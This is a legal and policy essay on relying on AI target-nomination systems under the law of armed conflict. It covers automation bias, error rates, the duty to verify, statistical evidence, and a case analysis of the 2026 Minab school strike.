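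Some evidence suggests that over-trust is weaker at work than in the laboratory. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of those that found it used online workers with no stake in the task, while studies of experts doing something like their own job found much weaker effects or none. The radiologists are an exception. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of advice on ethical military decisions, no participant who received a robot's advice reported following it blindly. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But people do not always know what has influenced them, and someone who distrusts a computer's morals may still trust it to recognise a launcher.

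The conditions of the review seem to matter at least as much as the people doing it. The cadets and pathologists formed their own view first and then could check the advice against something. Holbrook's participants also answered first but had nothing left to look at. This suggests having an analyst study unlabelled images of the warehouse and write down what the building appears to be before seeing the nomination. Holbrook and colleagues similarly propose either a period of deliberation before the AI's advice appears or showing the advice only on request. Having the analyst judge first would take longer and would not work for a rating built from hundreds of traits that no analyst could assess unaided.

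Rejecting a nomination should take no more work than approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labelling task and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort. A form that lets an officer approve a target with one click but requires a paragraph to reject it is likely to lower the detection rate.

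Better software can also make reviewers more likely to approve a wrong nomination. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose engineers halve the number of wrong nominations from 100 in 1,000 to 50, but the reviewers, who now rarely see a mistake, catch only 10% of them instead of 60%. If they still reject 5% of the correct nominations, the share of approved targets that are wrong rises slightly, from about 4.5% to 4.7%. The army will not notice this if it measures only the software. To test the reviewers as well, it can add nominations it knows are wrong to their queue, count how many they catch, and remove the rest before any attack. The planted errors have to resemble the real ones, because a reviewer who rejects an obvious hospital may still approve a civilian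 building that is harder to recognize, such as a bakery.

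## Whether relying on a known error rate can satisfy the duty

Suppose an army has tested its software and reviewers together, in the war it is fighting, and found that one in ten approved targets is not lawful. A commander who knows this figure receives another approved nomination and orders the strike without further checks, killing a civilian family. The commander could not tell from the figure that this nomination was wrong but knew that about a tenth were, so the figure could be either the commander's best defence or the best evidence against the commander.

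### The argument for reliance

The defence runs in four steps:

1. Article 57 imposes a duty of conduct, so a mistaken attack can be lawful if the attacker did everything feasible to verify the target.
2. Every method of verification makes mistakes, including methods that use no software.
3. It is reasonable to use a method that makes no more mistakes than the best feasible alternative.
4. A commander who acts on the output of such a method, knowing its error rate, has therefore done everything feasible.

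The first two steps of the argument are sound. A law that allowed no mistakes would forbid nearly all attacks, and the states that drafted the Protocol refused to write one. Teams of analysts without software also make errors, although armies rarely measure how often. If knowing about a 10% error rate were enough to make a method unlawful, armies would have a legal incentive not to test their methods.

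Michael Schmitt gives the argument its best factual support in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). A modern army collects more information than its analysts can sort, and overlooked or misdirected intelligence can contribute heavily to targeting errors. Systems like Gospel and Lavender can gather what the army already knows about a target, update it faster than people can, and leave analysts more time to assess it. Schmitt thinks it at least arguable that failing to use them would sometimes breach the duty to take precautions. If the law can require commanders to use a tool, it would be odd for the same law to condemn them for every mistake the tool makes.

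But Schmitt is defending a process in which people review the software's suggestions. By the Israeli military's account, on which he relies, an analyst examines each Gospel suggestion and can apparently open the raw intelligence behind it. A more senior intelligence officer then reviews the analyst's conclusion before a planning cell decides whether to attack. Under this process, a suggestion alone is never enough to treat a building as a lawful target. Schmitt had no first-hand knowledge of how Israeli forces used the systems, and he finds reports that some analysts accepted whatever the software produced "especially troubling". His article therefore supports using the software, but not acting on its output merely because it is usually right.

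### Comparing the software with its alternatives

The claim that a method is reasonable if it errs no more than the best alternative depends on a fair comparison. The software's error rate must be measured in conditions like those the commander faces, and Human Rights Watch warns that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* accepts that AI could reduce civilian harm if developers followed robust engineering practices, but concludes from reports about Gaza that this assumption "has proved false". Reports about one army cannot establish how others build their systems, but they do show why a commander needs test results rather than a general belief that computers make fewer mistakes.

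The error rate of the human analysts needs to be measured too, because a measured 10% for the software can't be reliably compared with a guess of 15% for the analysts. Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why a method that uses AI must flag more civilians than a slower human one, but there is also no reason to assume it flags fewer. An army could test both methods on the same 500 files, on people or buildings whose true status it has already established.

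Even a fair comparison of error rates can leave out how often the army uses each method. Suppose analysts working alone find 100 targets a month, of which 10% are wrong, while analysts with software find 1,000, of which 8% are wrong. Each attack is slightly less likely to be a mistake with the software, but mistaken attacks rise from 10 a month to 80. A defender of the software can answer that Article 57 applies to each attack and that an army may strike as many lawful targets as it can find. That answer is good for any single target but weaker for the decision to adopt the faster method. The duty also applies to that decision, so the army has to explain what the extra strikes achieve that justifies 70 more mistakes a month.

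The biggest problem with the comparison is that an army seldom has to choose between software and people, because it can use the software and then check the result. If 10% of the software's nominations are wrong, and a half-hour check against a second source would cut that to about 4%, the software alone is not the best feasible method, even if it beats analysts working alone. The claim about reasonable methods is acceptable if those methods include using the software with a check, but then it no longer justifies skipping the check.

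### A rate for the class and a duty about the target

Even if no better method than the software existed, using it would not by itself fulfill the duty. Suppose a hospital operates on the wrong patient once in every 100,000 operations. Despite this excellent record, a nurse still reads the patient's wristband before each operation, because the check takes a few seconds and the record does not show who is on the table. If the nurse skips the check and the surgeon removes a healthy kidney, the hospital cannot defend itself by citing its low error rate.

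A commander with a nomination that is 95% likely to be correct, and an idle drone ten minutes away, is in the same position. The 95% figure helps the commander estimate how likely the drone is to find an error. On Wolf's reading of feasibility, which weighs lives saved against military burden, a very low error rate can make a demanding check unnecessary, but the commander cannot infer from that rate that no easy check was available.

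The text of the law is also a reason not to rely on averages. An object must meet the definition of a military objective in the circumstances at the time, and Sari cites Frits Kalshoven, a scholar of the laws of war, for the point that commanders therefore cannot rely "exclusively on abstract categorisations". Sari also quotes the ICRC's view, in its paper on autonomous weapons, that instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own. A standing order to strike everyone rated above 90 is such an instruction.

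A defender of reliance could correctly object that every judgment about an individual relies on classes. The suspected rocket store is a warehouse with traffic at night, in a town, on a street with two bakeries, and each further fact moves it into a smaller class with a different error rate. The duty requires the commander to use the smallest class that feasible inquiries allow. Suppose 90% of the men whom a system flags are fighters, and staff hold a hospital roster showing that one flagged man drives a civilian ambulance. Nobody has measured what share of flagged ambulance drivers are fighters, but it is surely lower than 90%. A commander who has the roster, or could get it with a phone call, can no longer rely on the 90% average.

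### The cab company and the eyewitness

Philosophers of law have argued for decades about whether it is fair to hold someone responsible based on a statistic. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, Thomson (1986) imagines Mrs Smith driving home late when a taxi weaves towards her. She swerves into a parked car and breaks both legs. She cannot see the taxi's colour, but the Red Cab company operates six of every ten taxis in town that night. A civil court only has to find that Red Cab is more probably responsible than not, and 60% seems to be enough, but most people are uneasy about making the company pay.

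Thomson's criminal case involves a much higher probability. Two men who hate Summers, Tice and Simonson, independently shoot at him. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson fires five, and a single pellet kills Summers, so the probability that it came from Tice's gun is 95%. Thomson cites a survey in which more than two thirds of judges equated "beyond a reasonable doubt" with a probability of 95% or less, yet she expects readers to feel at least as uncomfortable about convicting Tice of murder.

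Thomson's explanation is that the statistical evidence lacks a causal connection to the fact in dispute. If a witness says the taxi looked red, its being red would explain why it looked that way. Red Cab's share of the market neither explains the accident nor results from it. Thomson suspects that this connection is what people mean by "individualized" evidence, though she grants that an eyewitness may be less reliable than a statistic. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare summarise her concern as being that a verdict based on a bare statistic is correct only by luck.

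*The Case for Sensitivity* presents a version of the puzzle in which the odds are equal. Most people would accept a 70% reliable witness's testimony that a bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company, but many would object to a finding based on the company's owning 70% of the buses. One explanation is that if the bus had belonged to someone else, the witness would probably have given a different answer, while the company's market share would have been the same.

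Target nominations can resemble either kind of evidence. Suppose nine in ten men in a district are fighters, and a system flags a man because he lives there. This is like the market-share evidence, since nothing he did affected the result. If the system flags a warehouse because lorries arrive at night, however, the evidence is individualized in Thomson's sense, because rockets inside would help to explain the lorries. The evidence is still weak, because a store of flour would explain them too. Evidence can be individualized even when it takes the form of a number. In Thomson's example, hiring statistics can support one rejected applicant's claim of racial discrimination because the same intention would explain both the statistics and the rejection.

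A rating built from hundreds of traits can mix the two kinds. A commander who sees only "90%" cannot tell whether it reflects what a man has done or where he lives and who his cousins are. An article in Responsible Statecraft says the basis of such a decision "cannot be cross-examined". That fits a rating nobody can break down into its component traits, but it exaggerates if applied to every targeting system, because an analyst can look again at a labelled photograph.

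#### The reply that all evidence is probabilistic

Eyewitness testimony is valuable as evidence only because people who give such testimony are usually right, which is also a fact about a class of people. Krauss (2022), in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, argues that statistics can be enough for civil liability or even a conviction. Courts do not consistently reject purely statistical evidence either. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* points out that judges accept it in some lawsuits, such as those over harm from toxic substances.

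This reply is convincing for the rules on doubt. A mistaken strike on a house does the same harm to the people inside whether the error came from an unreliable informant or an unreliable classifier. A well-calibrated 90% probability that takes account of everything staff know should count equally whichever source it comes from.

But a commander, unlike the judge in Mrs Smith's case, can often get more evidence by sending the drone, asking for a newer photograph or waiting until morning. The judge has to decide on the evidence that the parties have produced. Someone could therefore agree with Krauss about trials and still think that Article 57 requires the commander to look for more evidence. It also matters whether staff can investigate the evidence they already have. They can follow the lorries to see where they came from, but watching one man won't explain why nine in ten of his neighbours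 are fighters.

### Whether foresight turns mistakes into accepted harm

Suppose a commander approves 50 nominations, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are correct is about 0.5% (0.9^50). The commander can honestly believe that each target is probably lawful, but not that all 50 are lawful. On average, five of the strikes will hit civilians or civilian objects.

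A commander can foresee these deaths without intending them, since the mistaken strikes bring no advantage and the commander would rather avoid them. Similarly, a city that builds a motorway knows that some drivers will die on it but does not intend their deaths. At the International Criminal Court, where the crime of attacking civilians requires intent, a known 10% error rate would rarely be enough for a conviction. The commander faces a greater risk where recklessness is enough, especially after knowingly skipping a feasible check.

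An army that knows its error rate cannot claim to be surprised by mistakes. They are a predictable result of a method it chose, and the law tolerates them only if the army is doing what it feasibly can to reduce them. Human Rights Watch points to reports that officers spent 20 seconds reviewing each of Lavender's nominations, knowing that a certain share were wrong. If the reports are accurate, the main problem was that the army responded to its known error rate by checking less. Human Rights Watch fears that civilian protection will decline as states come to treat "probabilistic outputs as substitutes for legal assessment".

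#### Why proportionality does not obviously count these victims

The rule of proportionality covers incidental harm, including foreseen civilian deaths, from an attack on a military objective. A civilian whom the army has mistaken for a fighter is the target of the attack, so his death is not incidental in the ordinary sense.

Planners who ignore misidentification can substantially underestimate the number of civilians killed per fighter. If 1,000 strikes on suspected fighters at home each kill the suspect and four relatives, these planners expect 4,000 civilian deaths and 1,000 dead fighters, or four civilians per fighter. If 10% of the suspects are civilians, the true figures are 4,100 and 900, or nearly 4.6 civilians per fighter. None of the 1,000 assessments counts the 100 misidentified men as civilian deaths, and the 400 relatives killed with them also die for no military advantage.

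Planners could add the misidentified men to the expected civilian harm, which would at least count their deaths. But planners might then treat an attack on a civilian as something a large enough advantage can justify, when the law forbids making civilians the object of attack at all. It is safer to reduce the expected military advantage instead. The proportionality rule refers to the advantage "anticipated", and a commander who knows that one in ten of 1,000 suspects is a civilian should anticipate the benefit of killing 900 fighters, not 1,000. The misidentified men then depend on the duty to verify and the rules on doubt for their protection, which is another reason not to let an average error rate replace either.

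### When a method becomes indiscriminate

Article 51(4) of the Protocol prohibits indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks not directed at a specific military objective, those using a method or means that cannot be so directed, and those whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires. In each case the attack must also be of a nature to strike military objectives and civilians without distinction. Wolf thinks that using a system with an extremely high share of wrong nominations may amount to an indiscriminate attack if human reviewers do not correct them. Neither Wolf nor the Protocol gives a figure for how high that share must be.

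In a territory where 2% of the people are fighters, an army that picked targets at random would be wrong 98% of the time. A system that is wrong 10% of the time clearly distinguishes between fighters and civilians, though not well enough for an army to stop checking its selections. One that is wrong 60% of the time also does much better than chance, but most of the people it selects are civilians. The rules on doubt would forbid attacks based only on its selections, whether or not the method was indiscriminate, because even Norway's standard requires that a target be more likely lawful than not.

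Article 51(4) could matter more where a system's average error rate is acceptable but its error rate in a particular place is much higher. For example, a system that relies on phone records might be wrong 10% of the time overall but 70% of the time in a camp for displaced people, where almost everyone has recently changed phone and address. An army that knew this and kept using the system in the camp would struggle to explain how it was directing its attacks at fighters.

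Human Rights Watch is more concerned about attackers not knowing a system's error rate than about the rate being high. It argues that an attacker cannot limit effects that it cannot anticipate, so using a system with such effects breaks the rules "whether or not civilian harm in fact eventuates". But a bomb sent to the wrong house has the same blast as one sent to the right house, so its physical effects are no harder to limit. The prohibition on methods that an attacker cannot direct at a military objective seems a better fit, because an army with no idea how often its nominations are correct can hardly claim to be using them to direct its attacks. On either argument, measuring the error rate counts in the army's favour.

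Human Rights Watch nevertheless wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states meet conditions that include reliable data, explainable systems and meaningful human control. This proposal goes further than existing law. Read broadly, it would stop an army from acting on a well-tested match to an enemy radar signal as well as on a rating of someone's phone habits, although the legal objections to the two are very different.

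### When reliance is defensible

A narrower version of the argument for reliance survives all this. A commander may act on a nomination that could be wrong if four conditions hold:

- Staff know what share of nominations are wrong for this kind of target, from recent tests in similar conditions.
- They have taken into account everything else they know about this particular target.
- No further feasible check remains, and the army did not create the shortage of time merely to strike more targets.
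- The doubt that is left is small enough, given the harm a mistake would do.

The error rate helps with the last of these and, if low, can make a burdensome check unnecessary, but it does not help satisfy the second.

*Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* reaches a similar position from a different text, a political declaration on military AI under which commanders should "exercise appropriate care". The paper suggests that this means making a conscious decision for the particular context, informed by the system's function, the user's training, the target, the surroundings and the law. Knowing only that the system is 90% accurate gives a commander very little of this information.

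#### A radar identified by its own signal

Software picks up a transmission that matches an enemy air-defence radar and locates its source on a hill outside a town. In tests, 2% of such matches were wrong. The commander may rely on this nomination with very little further checking.

Like the Israeli Harpy, the software detects the feature that defines this kind of target. The signal comes from the object itself and is current, since the radar is transmitting now. The most likely mistakes are a civilian radar with a similar signal and a wrong entry in the signal library. Staff can compare the location with a map of airports, harbours and weather stations in about a minute, so they have to do it. The 2% figure is useful only if the tests included civilian radars like those in the area.

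If the radar stops transmitting, the commander should reconsider the attack. Sari reports that, according to the manufacturer, the Harpy aborts its attack when this happens. A silent radar is still a military objective, but it may be mounted on a lorry and have already moved.

#### A man flagged by his phone habits

Suppose a man changes phones every few months, has moved house twice this year and shares a messaging group with a known militant. Even if about 90% of the people with the same AI rating turn out to be fighters, the commander may not attack him on that basis.

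The man's habits are some evidence about him, and not only about his neighbours, because being a fighter would explain them. But a teacher who had fled the fighting twice might have the same record. Wolf leaves open how strongly such a combination of traits must correlate with being a lawful target. Schmitt thinks critics have made too much of the 20-second reviews, but even he says that a rocket launcher can take very little time to verify, and that verifying someone who is suspected of taking part in hostilities but is not currently fighting requires far greater effort.

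Someone other than the target may also have the phone. If one location alert in ten is wrong, the chance that the strike will hit a fighter falls from 90% to about 81%. Altiorem's *The Use of the Lavender in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, a summary of an article by Emelie Andersin, notes that facial recognition may help to verify who someone is but cannot determine their legal status. It might therefore reduce these errors, but it cannot establish that the person is a fighter.

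The man will probably be at home tomorrow too, so staff usually have time to watch him. Suppose that in a week of surveillance two thirds of fighters would do something recognisably military, and hardly any civilians would. If the man does nothing of the kind, the chance that he is a fighter drops from 90% to 75%. If he meets a rocket crew, staff have evidence about his own conduct, and the rating hardly matters. Striking him at home would raise a separate problem because, as Wolf remarks, it would appear to maximise the harm to others.

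#### A building taken from an old record

A database describes a building as a barracks. Auditors once compared a sample of new entries with the real buildings and found 97% of them correct. The commander is not permitted to rely on the entry for this building, because it is seven years old and the audit tested only new entries. This is the easiest of the four cases to decide.

The 97% measures whether analysts described buildings correctly when they made the entries, not whether the descriptions are still true. The errors that have built up since are concentrated in the oldest records. Because staff can easily identify the nominations more likely to be wrong by sorting the list by date, an average across all nominations does not excuse skipping the check.

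Someone has to check recent evidence of how people use the building. If cloud hides it from satellites for a week, the army can normally wait, because the building will still be there. If rockets are being fired from it tonight, the commander has new evidence and does not need the record.

#### A system so accurate that reviewers add errors

A future system gets only two of 1,000 nominations wrong. Human reviewers catch one of the two but also reject 5% of the correct nominations, about 50 real targets. Their review raises the number of errors from two to 51, so an engineer might reasonably conclude that the reviewers are making the system worse.

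The reviewers improve the outcome for civilians at the target, because the number of mistaken attacks has fallen from two to one. Reviewers who can only reject nominations cannot cause a mistaken attack, but they can make the army lose real targets, which Wolf counts as a military disadvantage. On Wolf's approach, the army could drop the review if the 50 lost targets were rocket launchers that would go on firing at its troops. If they were fixed depots, a second reviewer could check the rejections the next day.

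The answer changes if reviewers can also alter a nomination. Suppose they move the aim point in 20 cases and pick the wrong building in five of them. Mistaken attacks then rise from two to six. A duty meant to protect civilians should not require a step that kills more of them. Jensen's view that Article 57 calls for a certain analysis but does not specify who must perform it fits this case best. Jensen quotes Masahiro Kurosaki, who calls the human-centred approach "merely a product of the history" of this body of law. The ICRC would still insist that a human determine whether the attack is lawful. A commander can do that without moving the aim point, by asking what the nomination was based on and whether anyone knows something the system did not take into account.

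It would be very hard to prove that a system was this good. Even 1,500 thoroughly investigated nominations with no mistakes would show only that the error rate was probably below 0.2%, and armies seldom find out for certain what was inside that many buildings. Until an army has that evidence, it should keep its reviewers but restrict when they can reject a nomination. If they could do so only by naming a fact that the system had not used, the army would probably keep most of the 50 real targets, and the analyst who knew about the bakery could still stop the strike.

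## The Minab school strike as a test

On the morning of 28 February 2026, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood next to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces, in a building that had once belonged to the compound. US planners appear to have targeted it because of an old record. The case closely resembles the example of the barracks in a seven-year-old database entry, but the Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so much of the story depends on officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

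### What is on the record

The US government has admitted very little. Brad Cooper heads US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. On 19 May he said that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). In July members of Congress demanded the inquiry's findings, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). By 18 September the Trump administration had neither released them nor directly accepted responsibility, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press story in Gulf News. It appears not to have released them by early December either.

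The physical evidence is much better. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) quotes a September report by a UN fact-finding mission of independent experts. Investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the compound, and found that two munitions had hit the school a short time apart. Weapons specialists identified the munition as a Tomahawk, a precision-guided cruise missile. According to an Amnesty International analysis reported by Dawn, only US forces have used Tomahawks in this war. The mission concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact", which rules out a stray missile or damage from the strikes next door. This finding does not show that anyone knew the building was a school.

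US officials said strikes across Iran began at 9.45 that morning, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). The provincial governor put the attack on the school at 10.45. A teacher who survived put it at about 11.16, according to Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties. The missiles therefore hit the school between an hour and about an hour and a half into the war. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds and about three times their average pace over the first 38 days. A fixed site hit that early was almost certainly on a target list before the war began, but this is an inference.

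### How many people died

Airwars has identified at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. In April the Minab prosecutor announced a final toll of 156, replacing an earlier figure of 168. The 156 were 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports similar figures from the UN mission, with more than 150 dead, including about 120 children.

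Some sources still give higher figures, with Völkerrechtsblog reporting at least 165 and the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) at least 175. Early counts were difficult because rescuers could not at first identify about 40% of the bodies. Outside researchers also had little access. Amnesty International UK's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* explains that Amnesty's researchers could not speak directly to witnesses or victims' families because Iran's authorities had shut down the internet.

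Some outdated casualty figures stayed in use after they were corrected. In July, UN human rights experts wrote to Israel that the attack had killed at least 168 people, "almost all of them women and girls", in a letter published by the UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2026). The best-supported toll is 156 or 157, and three months before the letter the prosecutor had listed 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils. Boys had studied on the ground floor and girls upstairs.

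### What unnamed officials have said

In March the *New York Times* reported that a US military inquiry had preliminarily found the United States responsible. According to Völkerrechtsblog's summary of that report, outdated data had led staff to misidentify the school as part of a military base. The inquiry attributed the mistake to a "common – but sometimes devastating – human error in wartime" and denied that technology had caused it.

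Later reports made the error look less simple. An analyst had reportedly written a note about the site in 2019 in a system not connected to the target database. In July CNN reported that the military had decided to bypass warnings that called for targets to be re-verified. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which summarises CNN's reporting, adds that the military delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike. Investigators had been interviewing service members since March.

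In September Bloomberg described the unpublished inquiry. Investigators had found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI all contributed to the strike, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to the administration. The headline mentions only AI, but the article lists it as one of four causes. Bloomberg also reported that some Central Command staff had expected the Maven system to flag stale data. Palantir, which makes Maven, said that this was not its role.

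### Human error or reliance on AI

The March and September accounts may describe the same mistake, although they seem to conflict. If an officer wrongly assumes that software has checked the date of a record, the error is human, but relying on AI caused it. Völkerrechtsblog made this argument before the later reports appeared. It said that because such systems shape how staff process intelligence and make decisions, separating human error from the software may be a mistake.

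There is still no public proof that Maven proposed the school as a target. The old record could have reached the strike plan through an ordinary target list, with the software only matching a weapon to the target. In that case, the AI would have sped up the process but not caused the error. That would matter to engineers deciding what to repair, but it makes little difference under Article 57, because somebody had to verify the building before the attack whether a person or a program had proposed it.

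The misunderstanding about stale data is the clearest lesson for commanders who use decision support. Staff at headquarters apparently thought the software did part of the verification, but its maker did not think so. Both could have been sincere, but the duty was the military's. Staff could easily have checked by entering a record they knew was ten years old to see what happened.

### Which part of verification failed

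*When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the strike, starts from the premise that the IRGC Navy's buildings on the same block were a lawful target. Only the school building is in dispute, so the attackers had to verify it separately.

Of Sari's four components of verification, the assessment of reliability most clearly failed. Staff had information about the building, but it was out of date. According to Amnesty's analysis in Dawn, the school had been separate from the compound since at least 2016, at least nine years before the strike. Anyone assessing the reliability of a record that old would have had reason to check the site again. The legal characterization was then wrong too, because staff applied the right test but treated the school as if it were still a naval building.

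Individuation seems to have worked, since the missiles hit the building that planners had chosen. Better coordinates, which would have saved the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, would therefore have made no difference to the school. A Tomahawk flies to coordinates that staff have programmed, so no pilot was overhead who might have seen children in the yard.

It is also possible that nobody considered the school building separately. If planners took the compound's old outline and placed an aim point on each large structure inside it, they verified the compound as a military target but only assumed that each building was one. The seven detonation points fit this explanation but don't prove it. This would be a worse failure than misjudging a file on the school building, because the duty applies to each object attacked.

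The mistake would also have undermined the precautions for the strikes on the real naval buildings. An Iranian education official said the school had 264 pupils. Planners who thought it was a naval building would not have counted them in their estimate of the harm from hitting the compound, and would have had no reason to avoid a school morning. If they had known it was a school, they could have attacked the compound at night. Human Rights Watch asked early on, in *Investigate Iran School Attack as a War Crime* (2026), whether those responsible should have known that the school would be full before midday.

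### Which checks were feasible

An analyst could have found reason to doubt the record without secret intelligence. Public satellite images and research by Al Jazeera showed that the school had operated as an independent civilian site since 2016, with no access from the military checkpoints, according to New Lines Institute's *The Legal Implications of Targeting a Girls Elementary School in Iran*.

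The UN mission calls the school "clearly identifiable", but a school is easier to identify from above once you know it is there. A new wall and a separate gate could also mean that the navy had rented the building out or given it to another unit. The images would have shown that the building was no longer part of the compound, contrary to the record, but not what it was. A careful analyst would then have looked for its name or asked a colleague who knew the town.

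Checking the targets would have taken little effort. Twenty-five analysts, spending half an hour on each target, could have checked all 1,000 of the first day's targets in two and a half working days. The United States chose when to start the war, so the analysts could have done this beforehand.

The strongest military argument against delay is surprise. An opening attack may have to hit many sites at once, before the enemy can move its forces or fire back, and postponing the whole operation might have given it away. But studying existing photographs would not have warned anyone. If staff ran out of time, they could have left one building off the first day's list while they checked it. The navy might have emptied it by the next day, which would have been a real loss, but probably a modest one compared with the risk of striking a building in a town based on a nine-year-old description.

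The reported warnings make the argument from feasibility much stronger. If the military had a process requiring staff to re-verify old targets, it had already judged such checks to be practicable. If CNN's account is right, somebody decided to go ahead without them. That person should be able to explain what harm delaying this strike would have done, and wanting to hit more targets on the first day would not be a good enough reason.

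### What constant care required of the database

The 2019 note may turn out to be the most damaging fact about the database. If it recorded that the building was a school, the US government had that information for at least six years, but the people planning the attack could not find it. A system that fails in this way would hardly be the "effective" one that the ICTY committee expected of commanders.

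The United States accepts a customary duty to take feasible precautions, so doubt about whether the duty of constant care is also customary does not help it much here. It also used the record in an attack, so verifying the target included checking the condition of the database. The no-strike list should have been another safeguard. Either the school was missing from it, or nobody checked the target against it.

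Staff cuts may have contributed to the strike. Lawfare urged investigators to consider whether Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had made the attack more likely by dismantling offices that worked to reduce civilian harm. According to Erfan, Bloomberg's sources later listed staff cuts among the causes. A government may reorganise its headquarters as it likes, but it cannot then argue that a shortage of analysts made checking impracticable.

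### The argument that one mistake in thousands is a good record

A defender of the campaign could point out that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. If the school was the only target they misidentified, the error rate was below 0.01%, far lower than any rate reported for Lavender.

Nobody knows whether the Minab strike was the only one to which a stale target record contributed. Investigators from several countries examined it because it killed more than 100 children in a single morning. Reporters may never look into a missile strike that destroys an empty civilian warehouse listed as a depot. The experts who wrote to Israel passed on reports that the war had affected 1,507 schools. Blast from attacks on other targets may explain most of that damage, but without an investigation nobody can tell how many stale records contributed.

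Even if the rate is correct, it does not reflect the risk for this building, which belonged to a much smaller and riskier group: buildings in towns whose records nobody had reviewed for years. Staff could have identified that group before the war and checked each building in it with little effort.

### What the commanders should have known

The precautions that were feasible differed along the chain of command. The crew that launched the missiles received coordinates and could not see the site. Like the bomber crew over Belgrade, they had no sign of a mistake and no practical way to find one. A senior commander who approved a list of 1,000 targets could not reread every file and could reasonably rely on staff to have done so.

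But that commander should have known how the staff worked. It would have been enough to ask how old the oldest record on the list was, and who or what checked the dates. Asking the second question would have exposed the confusion over Maven. Twenty-seven years after Belgrade, a reasonable commander could foresee that a database might contain wrong entries.

Whoever decided to bypass the warnings has the weakest defense, because that person knew, or had every reason to know, that some records needed review. If the warnings covered this site specifically, going ahead was very hard to justify. If they covered only a backlog of thousands of overdue records, the official knew of a general risk but nothing about Minab. The decision might then have been reckless or merely careless, depending on how large the risk looked and what anyone did about it.

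Several organisations think the state's responsibility is already clear. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), a statement issued after the first reports about the inquiry, said the violation "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". Amnesty was more conditional, saying the apparent reliance on outdated intelligence would seriously violate the duty to take precautions.

Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, cautions that this body of law is ill-suited to giving the public quick legal clarity after an attack kills civilians. That is fair for the first few days, because the legal test depends on what the attackers knew and could have found out, which outsiders can rarely learn from the physical damage. By December, though, the main obstacle was the Pentagon's silence. The government could answer most of the open questions by releasing its inquiry.

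On the facts reported so far, the United States probably breached its duty to verify. It could easily have checked a fixed building, it had time to do so before a war that it chose to start, and its own files may have shown that the building was a school. A published inquiry could change this conclusion, for instance if it showed that analysts studied recent images and had specific evidence of naval use. No account so far suggests that they did.

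### Whether it was a war crime

*The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examines whether the evidence shows a violation. A second article, *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* (2026), addresses US accountability.

Beyond finding a breach, the UN mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both at Minab and in the town of Lamerd, where a strike the same day killed 22 people. The mission's report is not binding. The White House dismissed the Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, as unserious, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. As quoted by the Associated Press, their statements criticise the council and Iran but do not defend the decision to strike the school.

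The UN Fact-Finding Mission called the attack indiscriminate, which is surprising because the two precision missiles hit the building they were aimed at. According to Rona's (2026) summary in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, the mission reasoned that the attack resulted from a reckless failure to verify the target. The Protocol's definition of indiscriminate attacks includes those not directed at a specific military objective, and a school is not a military objective. A critic could answer that the attack was mistaken rather than indiscriminate, because the attackers directed the missiles at what they took to be a specific naval building.

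The mission's label would fit better if the inquiry showed that the military used a list it knew was unreliable. An army that ignores warnings about its records can hardly say that it directs its missiles at military objectives by relying on them. If the process normally caught bad entries and missed this one, the critic has the better argument. Rona thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. More evidence about how reliable the list was, and what the military knew about its reliability, would help most.

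A criminal conviction would also require proof that a particular person was responsible. The Asser Institute's article addresses whether a mistake excludes the commanders' criminal responsibility, a question any trial would raise. A mistake need not exclude it where recklessness is enough for guilt, and Lawfare calls on investigators to consider that possibility. The public evidence does not yet identify anyone who knew of the danger and ignored it. The obvious person to investigate is whoever decided to bypass the warnings. A court that requires an intention to attack civilians would be much less likely to convict, since every account so far describes people who thought they were attacking a naval building.

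### When a second machine check is independent

Central Command has reportedly responded by tightening its procedures and using more AI to verify intelligence. The tighter procedures are welcome, but the extra AI could help a great deal or hardly at all, depending on what evidence it uses.

Suppose a second program had reviewed the Minab target by reading the target database and writing a summary. The summary would have described the building as part of a naval compound. Using a different company's model would not have changed the result, because the second program would still have relied on the same evidence as the first.

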